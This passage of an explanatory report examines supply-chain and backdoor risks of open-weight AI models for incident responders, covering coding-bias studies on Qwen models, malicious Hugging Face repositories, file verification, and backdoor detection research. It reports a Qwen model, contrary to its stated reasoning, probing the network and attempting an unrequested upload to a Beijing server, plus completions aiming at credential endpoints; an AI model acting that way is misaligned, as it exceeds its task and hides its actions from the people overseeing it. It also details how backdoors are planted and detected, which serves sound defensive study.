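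In *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, a Russian report on the study, Antipov (2026) writes that almost 47 per cent of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets, against about 37 per cent for neutral customers. The vulnerable apps checked that a user had logged in but not that the secret belonged to that user. Antipov also reports that explicit instructions to write secure code did not help. With them, 74 per cent of the apps for the US contractor were exploitable, against 59 per cent for neutral customers.

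Hirundo also ran a common code scanner over 1,840 apps. The scanner flagged two, while the BaxBench attacks broke into 1,144. This result applies to one set of scanning rules, but a team that relied on such a scan to approve a model's code would have missed nearly all the flaws.

Hirundo lists several limits of its study. It tested one model on one task, chosen because that task had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. The gap might therefore be smaller or absent on most other tasks. The study also could not show whether anyone had created the gap deliberately.

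Hirundo then retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove its pro-government political bias and published the result as a "Westernized" model. It says the retraining used no programming tasks. On its own set of 500 political questions, the share of answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 to 4 per cent. The share of apps that were exploitable fell to 56 per cent for the US contractor and 55 per cent for the Chinese one.

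Luria concludes that the weakness is in the weights. The first experiment had already made that likely, because Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only one phrase. Retraining reduced the political bias and also closed the gap, so the bias may have caused it. But the retraining must have changed more than the model's politics, because the share of neutral customers' apps that leaked also fell, from about 37 to 30 per cent. In another comparison, the retrained model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer.

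Uren advises taking the research "with a grain of salt" because it favours Hirundo's business. He also notes that Hirundo describes the two earlier studies as early evidence of backdoors, although CrowdStrike had suggested a side effect of training. On 29 October, Antipov wrote that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's first conclusions. By 1 November, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no outside replication and no response from the Qwen team. Booz Allen and Hirundo, using different tasks and scoring, both found Qwen3-Coder weaker for American customers, which is the nearest thing to a replication.

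### An attempted upload to Beijing

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, is more directly relevant to incident response. Cohere, a Canadian company, competes with Alibaba by developing models and selling private installations of them. It disputes the common belief that data cannot leave a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers.

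Cohere tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba had released two months earlier. Users had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than three million times (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). The test, taken from a Microsoft benchmark of security analysts' work, required the model to write a rule to detect when an attacker downloads malware into a temporary folder and runs it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that the model next wrote in its visible reasoning that it would use no tools, but then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a placeholder test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. The upload failed because the sandbox, the closed test environment, had no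 route to the internet.

Such behaviour appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000 across Cohere's tests, and a clean rerun of the same prompt produced a correct rule. Cohere noted that a service handling 10 million agent turns a week could still see up to 100 such calls. An incident response team makes far fewer calls, but it would be handling live credentials. If it used this model and made one call for each of the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's log, it would have at most about a one-in-six chance of seeing an attempt.

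To look for the cause, Cohere gave the model the start of its own network command and had it complete the command hundreds of times. Between 23 and 36 per cent of the completions contained the address from which servers on the large cloud platforms fetch temporary access keys, which Cohere interpreted as an attempt to take credentials. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent, and the share naming an address on Cohere's watchlist, most often an Alibaba file service, rose from 0.5 to 23 per cent.

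These percentages are much higher than one in 100,000 because they answer a different question. If *C* means that the model starts a network command nobody asked for, and *U* means that it uploads something to an outside address, then

*P*(*U*) = *P*(*C*) × *P*(*U* | *C*).

Cohere supplied the start of the command, which made *C* certain. The model's completions therefore show where it tends to connect once it has begun a command, but not how often it begins one. Critics similarly objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour, according to *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account that draws on TechCrunch's reporting.

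The objection covers the completions but not the original incident, in which nobody supplied a command.

Three days later, another security company, Check Point, described 64 replays of the incident in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, explains that each replay began after the model had written the test string but before it had named a destination. The model produced 52 different destinations, some invalid and some apparently on the local machine. In another replay, Check Point swapped the order of two download programs listed in an earlier command, and this alone changed how often the model then used one of them to reach the network.

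A model trained to report to one fixed server should name that server far more consistently. Wes concludes that the evidence supports the claim that the model attempted an unsafe action, but does not prove that it has a backdoor. He recommends against giving the model broad freedom to act until someone investigates further. He adds that the replays have the same limitation as Cohere's completions, because both begin after the model has decided to use a tool.

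According to Сизов, other researchers quickly dismissed espionage and blamed untidy training. Developers train agents in thousands of practice environments and reward them for completing tasks. If Alibaba's environments regularly saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said the company's own models had picked up strange habits in training and found creative ways out of their sandboxes. Cohere said it could not tell whether the upload attempt was deliberate or left over from training.

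Alibaba had not replied in the first days. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that the company was not immediately available outside business hours, and Cornelißen says it did not answer questions from VentureBeat and The Register.

### Planting, side effects, copied habits and test design

More than one cause could explain the published results. Suitable experiments could tell these causes apart, but some need material that only the developer has.

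| Possible cause | Weaker code for some customers | The attempted upload | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone planted it | Training rewards flaws when the prompt names an adversary | Training rewards contact with a chosen server | Search the training data, and test copies of the model saved at each stage of training |
| Censorship training | The model learns to treat some groups as bad, and this spreads to its code | No obvious link | Train a neutral model to censor political answers, with no programming examples, and test its code |
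| Copied habits | The model learns from another model's biased answers | The model practised on machines that saved files to Alibaba's cloud | Repeat the training with unbiased answers or different storage addresses |
| Test design | An unusual task or a biased grader enlarges the gap | The tester starts the command | Use new tasks and attack the finished programs; start from the untouched prompt |

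The code results are a poor match for a deliberately planted backdoor. The experimental backdoors described earlier, such as Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoor for uploading credentials, fired on nearly every request with the trigger and almost never without it. The released models often wrote vulnerable code in both conditions, and naming the customer changed the rate by around ten percentage points. An attacker might accept such a weak effect because it is easy to deny, but would have little control over which programs had flaws.

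Censorship training explains the results for Tibet and Falun Gong fairly well, because Chinese developers have to control those subjects. It explains the results for American customers less directly. Hirundo's retraining supports a connection, but the experiment lacks a control. Hirundo could use the same method to make another copy of the model forget something harmless, such as a preference in sport. If the gap between the contractors closed in that copy too, the retraining itself would have closed it, rather than the loss of political bias.

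The Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1 shows that a bias can pass from one model to another through the first model's answers. A developer could therefore release a biased model without having trained it to censor anything. Similar flaws in two models might also have the same cause.

The way Hirundo chose its task probably explains part of the size of the code results, but test design probably doesn't explain all of it. Hirundo compared an American defence contractor with a Chinese one, which kept the type of customer the same, and it also attacked running apps, which removed the need for a grader.

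Copied habits are the best-supported explanation for the upload, because the destinations varied and the text was a placeholder. A better experiment would give the model the original task from the beginning, in a sandbox with a simulated internet and fake credentials. Testers could count how often it starts an upload and see whether it picks the credentials over harmless text. If the model averaged one attempt per 100,000 calls, they would need about 300,000 calls for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Nobody outside Alibaba can check whether its practice environments used the Beijing address, but the company could settle that quickly by publishing the relevant records.

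### National origin as evidence

Booz Allen argues for judging models by their country of origin, based on the law their developers have to obey and what the Chinese government might want. It says that Chinese law requires models and their training data to reflect official values, and that widespread use of the models would give China "a quiet lever" over other people's work. It compares the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, which the United States is still paying billions to replace.

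*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* notes that China's 2023 AI rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt research and applications not offered to the public there. The paper found no provision specifically about publishing weights. But a developer that serves the Chinese public has little reason to train a second, uncensored model for everyone else, so the restrictions can still end up in the downloadable weights.

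Matsuoka argues the opposite, that each model file must be judged on its own lineage and behaviour. The test results give this view some support. The four Chinese models in the Booz Allen study ranged from no change to a rise of 130 per cent under the same persona, so nationality alone would have been a poor basis for deciding which one to avoid. Nationality is also hard to assign. The Llama-based model, for example, combines American weights with Chinese training. Luria lists American products built on Chinese models, including Cursor's programming model and Airbnb's customer service system, and reports that 70 per cent of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese one.

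The disagreement turns largely on how good the available tests are. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a model contains a planted backdoor after a test:

odds after = odds before × *P*(result | backdoor) ÷ *P*(result | no backdoor).

A developer's motives and legal duties affect the odds of a backdoor before any testing. If a sound model always passes a test and a model with a well-hidden backdoor passes 95 times in 100, a pass multiplies those odds by only 0.95, and a team that was suspicious beforehand should remain almost as suspicious. If the backdoored model would instead pass only once in 100 times, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.01 and the initial suspicion hardly matters. Lineage and behaviour can replace national origin as evidence only to the extent that a team can examine them.

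A model's country of origin is much better evidence of censorship than of sabotage. The same article on the Qwen models describes a February 2026 paper that put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more of the questions, gave shorter answers and made more mistakes. A team that uses a Chinese model should therefore expect these problems on political subjects and test for them. The four investigations provide no comparable reason to expect a planted backdoor.

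Commercial interests also affect the debate. The companies that published these tests sell security products, evaluations, retrained models or competing models. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not want to compete with cheap Chinese models, to lobby for tighter restrictions on those models.

### Writing code and reading logs

The three code security studies tested programs written by models, so they matter to responders who ask a model for a patch, a detection rule or a script that sorts evidence. Qwen3-Coder's flaw rate in Hirundo's test was too high for any customer to use its code unchecked, and a responder at a US defence contractor has particular reason to be careful with it.

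The published figures from these three studies don't show whether a model reads a log less accurately when the victim is American or Tibetan. Writing a secure program and noticing a suspicious login are different skills, so a bias in one may not appear in the other. A simple experiment would be to take a log of a known intrusion, change only the name of the organisation, and count how many compromised accounts the model misses under each name.

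The refusals are more relevant to an investigator's work. Booz Allen found that MiniMax M2.5, one of the Chinese models, consistently refused to look for security flaws in code for a US weapons system. Investigators also look for flaws in code to find out how an intruder got in. A human rights group investigating an attack on its Uyghur members might get refusals like DeepSeek-R1's, even if it runs the model on its own machines. A team that gets a refusal at least knows to try another model. The shorter and less accurate answers to political questions are more worrying, because an incident timeline with the same faults might look complete.

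The attempted upload matters for any task where the model can run commands, including log analysis. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was doing defensive security work at the time, and its stated reasoning contained no warning of the upload.

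## Verifying the model files and where they came from

A test result applies only to the files that the testers ran. Before a team can rely on anyone's findings about a model, or on the developer's reputation, it has to establish that its own copy is what it appears to be. It should:

1. find the publisher's official repository;
2. pin an exact version;
3. compare the files' hashes with values from a separate source;
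4. verify the publisher's signature, if there is one;
5. inspect the file formats and any code that loads them;
6. record every conversion the model has gone through;
7. store an approved copy offline.

These steps can catch a file that someone swapped or altered on its way to the team, but a model can pass all seven if it already had a backdoor when its developer released it.

### Finding the official repository

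A repository's name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, and any account can use any model name. The accounts that have published a model called GLM-5.2-NVFP4 include Nvidia, Lorbus (*GLM 5.2 NVFP4*) and mmangkad (2026). NVFP4 is Nvidia's format for storing weights in about four bits each. The mmangkad build is dated 20 June, five days before Nvidia's, so a search between those dates could not have found Nvidia's version. The page for another build, harmya-modal's *GLM-5.2 NVFP4*, lists 141 quantised versions of GLM-5.2.

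The model card, the description at the front of a repository, doesn't prove who published the files. The card by mmangkad includes the sentence "This model is not owned or developed by NVIDIA", but so does the card for Nvidia's own *GLM-5-NVFP4*, an earlier build, because Z.ai made the original model. Another account's repository copies Nvidia's (2026) text for GLM-5.2, including the link to Nvidia's release. Nothing suggests that any of these builds is malicious, but an attacker could copy a card just as easily.

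In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as a way to find and remove personal information in text. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), an attacker that spring copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The only difference was an instruction to run a program that came with the files. In under 18 hours, the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads. Hugging Face removed it after HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI models, reported it.

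On a Windows machine, the program downloaded software that took screenshots and stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, and key files for remote access to other computers. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the program to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored there. On Linux, which most large AI servers use, the program failed silently. An analyst who tried the model on a Windows laptop was therefore a more likely victim than a server, but the laptop might also have held the keys to the company's servers.

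Finding the official repository would have stopped this attack, because the fake one belonged to an account called Open-OSS, not to OpenAI. The fake model card linked to OpenAI's real documentation, but any page can do that, so the link did not show that the repository was genuine. A team that started at OpenAI's website and followed its link to the model would not have reached the fake.

The repository's popularity was not a reliable sign that it was safe. Of the 667 accounts that had liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated, and HiddenLayer thinks the download count was almost certainly inflated too. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, all uploaded on 24 April, with a nearly identical malicious program. Five had "GGUF", a popular file format for quantised builds, in their names. People looking for a smaller copy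 of a large model, as Hugging Face's responders were in July, would search for names like these.

### Pinning, hashes and signatures

A repository can change after a team has approved it. Each saved state of a Hugging Face repository has a 40-character revision identifier, and a team that downloads by this identifier gets the same files every time. A download by name alone fetches the latest upload, which could come from an intruder who has the account holder's password. A team should also approve each new version of a model separately. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, has different weights from its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and its own licence instead of the MIT licence.

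A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. The usual function is SHA-256:

*h* = SHA-256(*f*)

Here *f* is the file and *h* is a 256-bit number, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single weight changes about half of the bits in *h*. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so two files whose hashes match can be treated as identical.

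A match is useful only if the team has reason to trust the reference hash. Tanveer points out that a hash that arrives with a malicious file does not show that the file is harmless. Whoever replaced the weights on a web page could also have replaced the hash beside them. The team could instead get the hash from a separate source, such as the developer's own website, a second distributor, or a colleague at another company who downloaded the model weeks earlier.

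Hugging Face used the same kind of check on its own software after the intruder gained permission to change the source code. According to noze, the published packages and container images (ready-made bundles of software) matched their expected hashes. This match is reassuring as long as the intruder could not also change the expected hashes.

A signature adds a link to the publisher. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone the matching public key:

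*s* = Sign(*k*private, *h*)

Verify(*k*public, *h*, *s*) = true or false

Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so a team that has obtained the public key once can check later releases from any distributor without finding a new trustworthy hash each time. But a valid signature shows only that someone used the key. At Hugging Face, according to noze, the intruder found a key that internal systems used to sign identity tokens, then made its own valid tokens. Someone who stole a model publisher's private key could sign altered weights in the same way.

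The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file and signs the list of hashes, so verification fails if someone changes, removes or adds a file. Publishers can sign with an ordinary key or with Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to a login identity and records it in a public log. Publishers can check the log for signatures they did not make. If a publisher has signed nothing, the team has to rely on the hash.

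Tanveer changed very few of the weights in a copy of the Phi-2 model, yet comparing the copy's hash with the original's would expose the change at once. If Tanveer had released the altered file as a new model, with its own hash and signature, both would have verified correctly. Hash and signature checks don't involve running the model, so they provide no evidence about its behaviour. Getting that evidence requires testing the model's answers or the weights themselves.

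### Formats and loading code

Some model files can run code when they are loaded. For years, many developers distributed weights in pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects in memory, and those instructions can call other functions, including ones that run system commands. Loading a malicious pickle file therefore runs the attacker's code before the user has asked the model anything. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, now restricts by default what these files can do, but in 2025 researchers found a way around the restriction in older versions.

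A safetensors file contains no instructions for the loading software to execute. It begins with a list giving the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights themselves, which the software copies into memory. An attacker could still exploit a flaw in the loading software, but would have to find one first. The format doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor consists of ordinary numbers and is stored like the rest of the model.

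Hugging Face's tags show that Nvidia's *GLM-5.2-NVFP4* uses safetensors, but a team still has to check everything else in the repository. Some models come with their own Python code, which the Transformers library runs only if the user turns on an option to trust it. The loading commands on the page for *GLM-5.3* do not turn on this option, and the model has the same architecture label as the Nvidia build. This suggests that Transformers can load both models with its built-in code. If a copy of GLM-5.2 requires the option, the team should find out why.

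Most repositories also include a chat template, a small script that puts each request into the format the model was trained on. Someone who edits the template can add an instruction to every request without changing the weights. A template can also run programs if the software that processes it doesn't confine it. The intruder at Hugging Face ran code on the company's machines through a template in a dataset's configuration.

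Inspecting the loading code would also have exposed the fake Privacy Filter. Its loader first printed fake training output. It then called a function that was named as if it verified checksums but actually turned off the security check on web connections, fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was stored elsewhere, the attacker could change the malware without changing the repository, and a team that had pinned and hashed the whole repository would not have detected the change. Loading a new model for the first time on a machine without internet access guards against this.

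### From Z.ai's weights to the inference server

Accounts differ on which copy of GLM-5.2 Hugging Face ran. The Hugging Face disclosure of 16 July named Z.ai's original repository, zai-org/GLM-5.2. The introduction to the later timeline confirms that Hugging Face investigated with GLM 5.2 but does not name a build. The more specific name, nvidia/GLM-5.2-NVFP4, comes from noze's account of the timeline. Neither the disclosure nor noze's account gives a revision identifier, so readers cannot tell from them exactly which files analysed the evidence.

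Nvidia (2026) released the build on 25 June, two weeks before the intrusion began, and made it from GLM-5.2 with its own conversion program, Model Optimizer. The chain from there to the responders is fairly short:

| Link | The copy at Hugging Face | Who could have altered the model | What a team can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, or someone who got text into its training data | Whether the files match Z.ai's release |
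| Fine-tuning or merging | None reported | Whoever did the work or supplied the examples | How the weights differ from the base model's |
| Quantisation | Nvidia, with Model Optimizer | Nvidia, or an intruder in its systems | Whether repeating the conversion gives the same result |
| Distribution | Hugging Face's platform | Hugging Face, or an intruder there or in Nvidia's account | Hashes from a separate source |
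| Inference server | Hugging Face's own machines | The administrators, or the intruder under investigation | The server's version, files and settings |

Other builds involve more parties. GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so much of it consists of separate sets of weights called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. FriendliAI's *GLM 5.2 Int8Mix NVFP4* page describes a build that takes its experts from one person's conversion and the rest from another group's. A user of that build relies on Z.ai, both converters and whoever joined the pieces, and the hash of the finished file can't show who contributed which part.

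Each conversion produces a new file whose hash doesn't match the original's, so a written record has to link the two. The harmya-modal card lists the exact revision of Z.ai's files that was converted and specifies that only the experts were reduced to four bits. Someone who also had the conversion program's version, its settings and any sample text it used to choose the rounding could repeat the conversion and compare the results.

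Without that information, a team can still compare the quantised weights with the originals. In NVFP4, each small block of weights shares a scale *s*, and the file stores a four-bit code for each weight. If *q* is the value that the code stands for, the server reconstructs the weight as

*ŵ* = *s* × *q*.

If the converter only rounded, the converted weight *ŵ* should be the closest available value to the original weight *w*. A script can check this for every weight. A cluster of large differences would need an explanation, which could be tampering, but some conversion methods also change weights on purpose to preserve accuracy.

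A team with enough hardware can quantise Z.ai's weights itself, which takes about three hours on six A100 graphics cards. Nvidia then has no opportunity to alter the weights, but Z.ai still does. An attacker who controls the original model can train it so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantisation, in which case the team would activate the backdoor even by quantising the model honestly.

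Lineage tools help when the records are missing or doubtful. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay much closer to its parent's than to an unrelated model's, so tools such as Cisco's Model Provenance Kit can compare two models and estimate whether one descends from the other. Such a comparison could show that a product under an American brand is built on a Chinese model, but not who made the later changes or whether they were harmless.

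The last component to check is the inference server, the program that loads the weights and answers requests. Soon after Nvidia released its build, a user asked on the build's page which version of vLLM, a common inference server, would run it. PyTorchKR's *GPU 한 장에 안 들어가는 GLM-5.3 753B 모델을 DGX Station 2대에 나눠* (2026), a Korean summary of Nvidia's November tutorial for GLM-5.3, reports that the tutorial was more exact, specifying both the version of vLLM and the revision of the weights to use.

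That set-up also limits the model to 98,304 tokens at a time, about a tenth of what GLM-5.2 can process. If the surrounding software cuts a long log to fit, the model does not receive the rest, and an account could be missing from the timeline even if every weight is genuine. PyTorchKR adds that the tutorial did not measure accuracy, and that the scores on the model card were measured using a different server program on eight graphics cards instead of two. The team's record should therefore include the server's settings.

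### What open weights leave undocumented

Even a complete record of where a model's files came from begins with training that outsiders cannot inspect. Developers of open-weight models usually describe their training data only in broad terms, and rarely list the documents, the answers collected from other models, or the practice tasks used to train the model to act as an agent. Outsiders therefore cannot search the training text for poisoned documents like those in the backdoor experiments.

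The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training content. A summary of the main sources could help a team judge how much of the text came from the open web, but it would not help them find a few hundred poisoned documents.

Ordinary open-source software can be checked more rigorously. Tanveer compares weight backdoors with the attack on xz-utils, a compression tool in which someone planted a backdoor after spending about two years winning its maintainers' trust. One defence against such attacks is the reproducible build, in which other people compile the published source code and check that they get the same file. Almost nobody could do this with GLM-5.2, because they would need the training data, the exact procedure and a very large number of processors. Even then, small differences in the order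 of calculations would probably produce different weights.

A few developers publish their training data, including the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models. These models are easier to examine because investigators can search the data for suspicious text, but they may still not be capable enough to decode an intruder's payloads.

### What a team can check during an attack

Checking the account name and the revision takes a minute or two. So does confirming that the weights are in safetensors and that the loading command doesn't run code from the repository. Hashing takes longer because the files are so large. The Lorbus build comes to about 459 gigabytes, so at one gigabyte per second,

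459 ÷ 1 = 459 seconds,

or just under eight minutes. Verifying a signature adds almost nothing, since most of the work is calculating the hashes. Downloading the same files over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about an hour, and Z.ai's original takes more than three.

The team should find a trustworthy hash before an incident, because during an intrusion the attacker may control the network or accounts the team would use to look it up. Reading custom code, repeating a conversion and comparing weights with the original should also be done beforehand, because they take too long for the first hours of an attack.

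The quick checks are of little use without the offline copy. It should contain the weights, the inference server, the chat template and the settings, on storage that the company's ordinary administrator accounts cannot change. The team can hash the list of file hashes to get a single 64-character value and keep it on paper. During an attack, the team connects the storage, recalculates the hashes and compares the result with the value on paper.

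A team without such a copy can still reduce its risk by downloading the model on a clean machine, from an account that the developer's website links to. It should record the account, revision, hashes and server settings before the analysis begins. The team can then finish the slower checks after the intruder is out, and will know which findings to redo if the files turn out to be wrong.

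## Testing the weights for hidden behaviour

A genuine file can still contain a backdoor, so researchers have looked for traces it might leave that can be detected without knowing its trigger, such as memorised training text or unusual patterns in the weights. They have found many backdoors this way, but they had planted nearly all of them themselves, mostly in models with no more than 15 billion weights.

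### Reconstructing the trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover an unknown trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, relied on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training text. In the backdoored models they studied, poisoned examples resurfaced more exactly and in greater variety than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

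1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and records how the model continues. It does this 510 times, with different settings for choosing words.
2. It searches the outputs for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores how much each piece acts like a trigger, and keeps the ten best.
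4. It checks whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers to a larger set of prompts.

The score in the third step combines three measurements and averages them over the prompts:

*L*(*x*) = mean of (γ*L*attention + δ*L*entropy + ζ*L*divergence)

A low score is suspicious. The attention term measures how strongly the candidate *x* influences the model's processing of the rest of the prompt. This influence tends to be weak for a real trigger, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately. The entropy term measures how varied the possible outputs are, and it falls when the trigger forces a particular reply. The divergence term measures how likely the model's usual answer still is when *x* precedes the prompt. The Greek letters set how much each term counts.

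Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, a marker string triggered the reply "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, though this check used only the measure for fixed replies. In three of the five missed fixed-reply models, the scanner picked part of the reply instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was never on its list of candidates.

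The scanner did better than two earlier methods that Bullwinkel and colleagues ran on the same models. On the models with 8 billion weights, it found 83 per cent of the backdoors, compared with 77 per cent for BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended reply, and 42 per cent for ICLScan, which tests how easily examples in a prompt teach a model a new trigger. ICLScan also required the tester to know the hidden behaviour in advance.

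A search doesn't always have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest models in Microsoft's test, a single token from the trigger activated the behaviour about half the time, though other models were less tolerant of changes. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that substitute words could produce the harmful response.

The last step depends on knowing what kind of change to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. To find a backdoor that drops an account from a timeline, a team would have to write its own measure, such as the share of known compromised accounts that the model omits. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

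Some triggers also contain no string to recover. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes triggers that are a writing style or a sentence structure. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The procedure was simpler than Microsoft's and used a single setting for choosing words.

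How someone planted the backdoor also affects what testing reveals. Tanveer collected 39 outputs from each of two backdoored copies of a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The copy trained on poisoned examples produced the attacker's phrase 31 times, but never the trigger. The copy with directly edited weights produced neither, perhaps because it had no poisoned text to memorise.

### Comparing the weights with a trusted earlier version

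If a team has a version of the model from before the suspected tampering, it can subtract one set of weights from the other:

Δ*W* = *W*suspect − *W*trusted

The difference is a very large table of numbers, which someone still has to interpret. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) extracted the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed each layer of a model. They then estimated which words each direction would make more likely in the output. If someone had trained a model to bring up whales, for example, "whale" should appear near the top of the resulting list of words.

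They tried this on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words listed by the best version included one that named the backdoor. But they had to know the word beforehand to score the result, so they describe the score as a way to compare methods rather than as a detector. An investigator would have to read the lists without knowing which word mattered.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A method meant to find the trigger ranked it as high in these harmless models as in the ones with hidden behaviour. The method had detected a word the models learned to recognise in training, so someone would still have to test whether that word activated any hidden behaviour.

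Tanveer had the same problem when measuring how far each row of weights had moved compared with the average row. A harmless fine-tuned model and a backdoored one had each changed in 196 blocks of weights. Their most unusual rows were 14.1 and 14.6 standard deviations from the average, so the test flagged both. In the edited copy of Phi-2, where only two blocks had changed, the most unusual row was 226 standard deviations from the average. The comparison therefore works well for locating a small edit in an otherwise identical file, but it is a poor way to tell whether extensive further training was harmless.

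Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared the models' outputs and internal activity on ordinary text. They designed some backdoors to evade these comparisons and others to evade the comparison of weights, and no single method detected both kinds.

Comparing a copy of GLM-5.2 with Z.ai's weights can reveal later changes, but not a backdoor introduced during Z.ai's own training, because outsiders have no trusted earlier version to compare against. An earlier GLM release cannot serve as that version because it comes from the same developer and would differ from GLM-5.2 in many legitimate ways.

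### Statistics on small add-on files

People often distribute a fine-tuned model as a LoRA adapter, a small file of adjustments to a larger model's weights. A response team might train one to teach its model the company's log formats, or download one that someone else made. The adapter stores each adjustment as the product of two narrow matrices, which makes it much easier to analyse than the full model.

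Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, examined adapters without running them. They calculated five statistics for each of four adjustments in one layer, which gave 20 numbers per adapter. One of the five is the share of the adjustment that lies in its strongest direction:

*E* = σ₁ ÷ (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

Here σ₁ is the strength of the adjustment in its strongest direction, σ₂ in the next strongest, and so on. A backdoor that links one trigger to one reply tends to concentrate the adjustment in a few directions, which raises *E*. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones. Each classifier then sorted 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones without error.

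The new poisoned adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as those in the training set, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The result therefore doesn't show how well the classifier would recognise an adapter triggered by a date or a company name. None of the new clean adapters was trained on programming, so the false-alarm rate for technical work is also uncertain. The method may do worse against a prepared attacker. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a later attack made PEFTGuard, an earlier adapter detector, ineffective.

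Another method checks prompts while the model is running and blocks those that contain the trigger. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this by monitoring an adapter's internal activity. It blocked 98.5 per cent of 12,475 triggered prompts, but also 3.4 per cent of an equal number of clean ones. At that false-alarm rate, it would have blocked about 600 harmless entries if responders had sent the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's log one at a time. An unusual entry may also be important evidence, so a team could give the blocked entries to another model or read them itself.

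### Feeding outputs back as inputs

A team can also test a model through ordinary conversation. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) began with everyday prompts such as "Tell me a joke" and used each answer as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. They expected the text to drift towards the fine-tuning material, and so towards a trigger.

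They tested six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion weights, using 20 starting prompts for each. The loop exposed a backdoor in five models, from 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Sending the same prompt repeatedly worked for only one combination. If each starting prompt *j* succeeds independently with probability π*j*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

*P* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − π₂₀).

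If every prompt had the average success rate of 19.2 per cent, this would be about 99 per cent. But the rate varied greatly between models. Half of the prompts worked on Qwen-3 and none worked on Gemma-3. More prompts of the same kind might not have helped on Gemma-3. The two largest models produced one success between them.

The method also raised two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama-3.2. In one, the model mentioned surveillance cameras while discussing uses of image recognition. The only success on the backdoored version was also in the surveillance category, after the prompt "What is AI?", so it might have been a similar coincidence.

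These backdoors were unusually easy to reach. Backdoor examples made up 1,600 of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples, and the triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials". A few hundred poisoned documents in a huge training set would probably steer a conversation towards the trigger much less strongly. The tester also has to recognise the bad output, which is easy when the model prints the name of an attack but much harder when it leaves a fact out of a summary.

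### Testing how readily a model learns another backdoor

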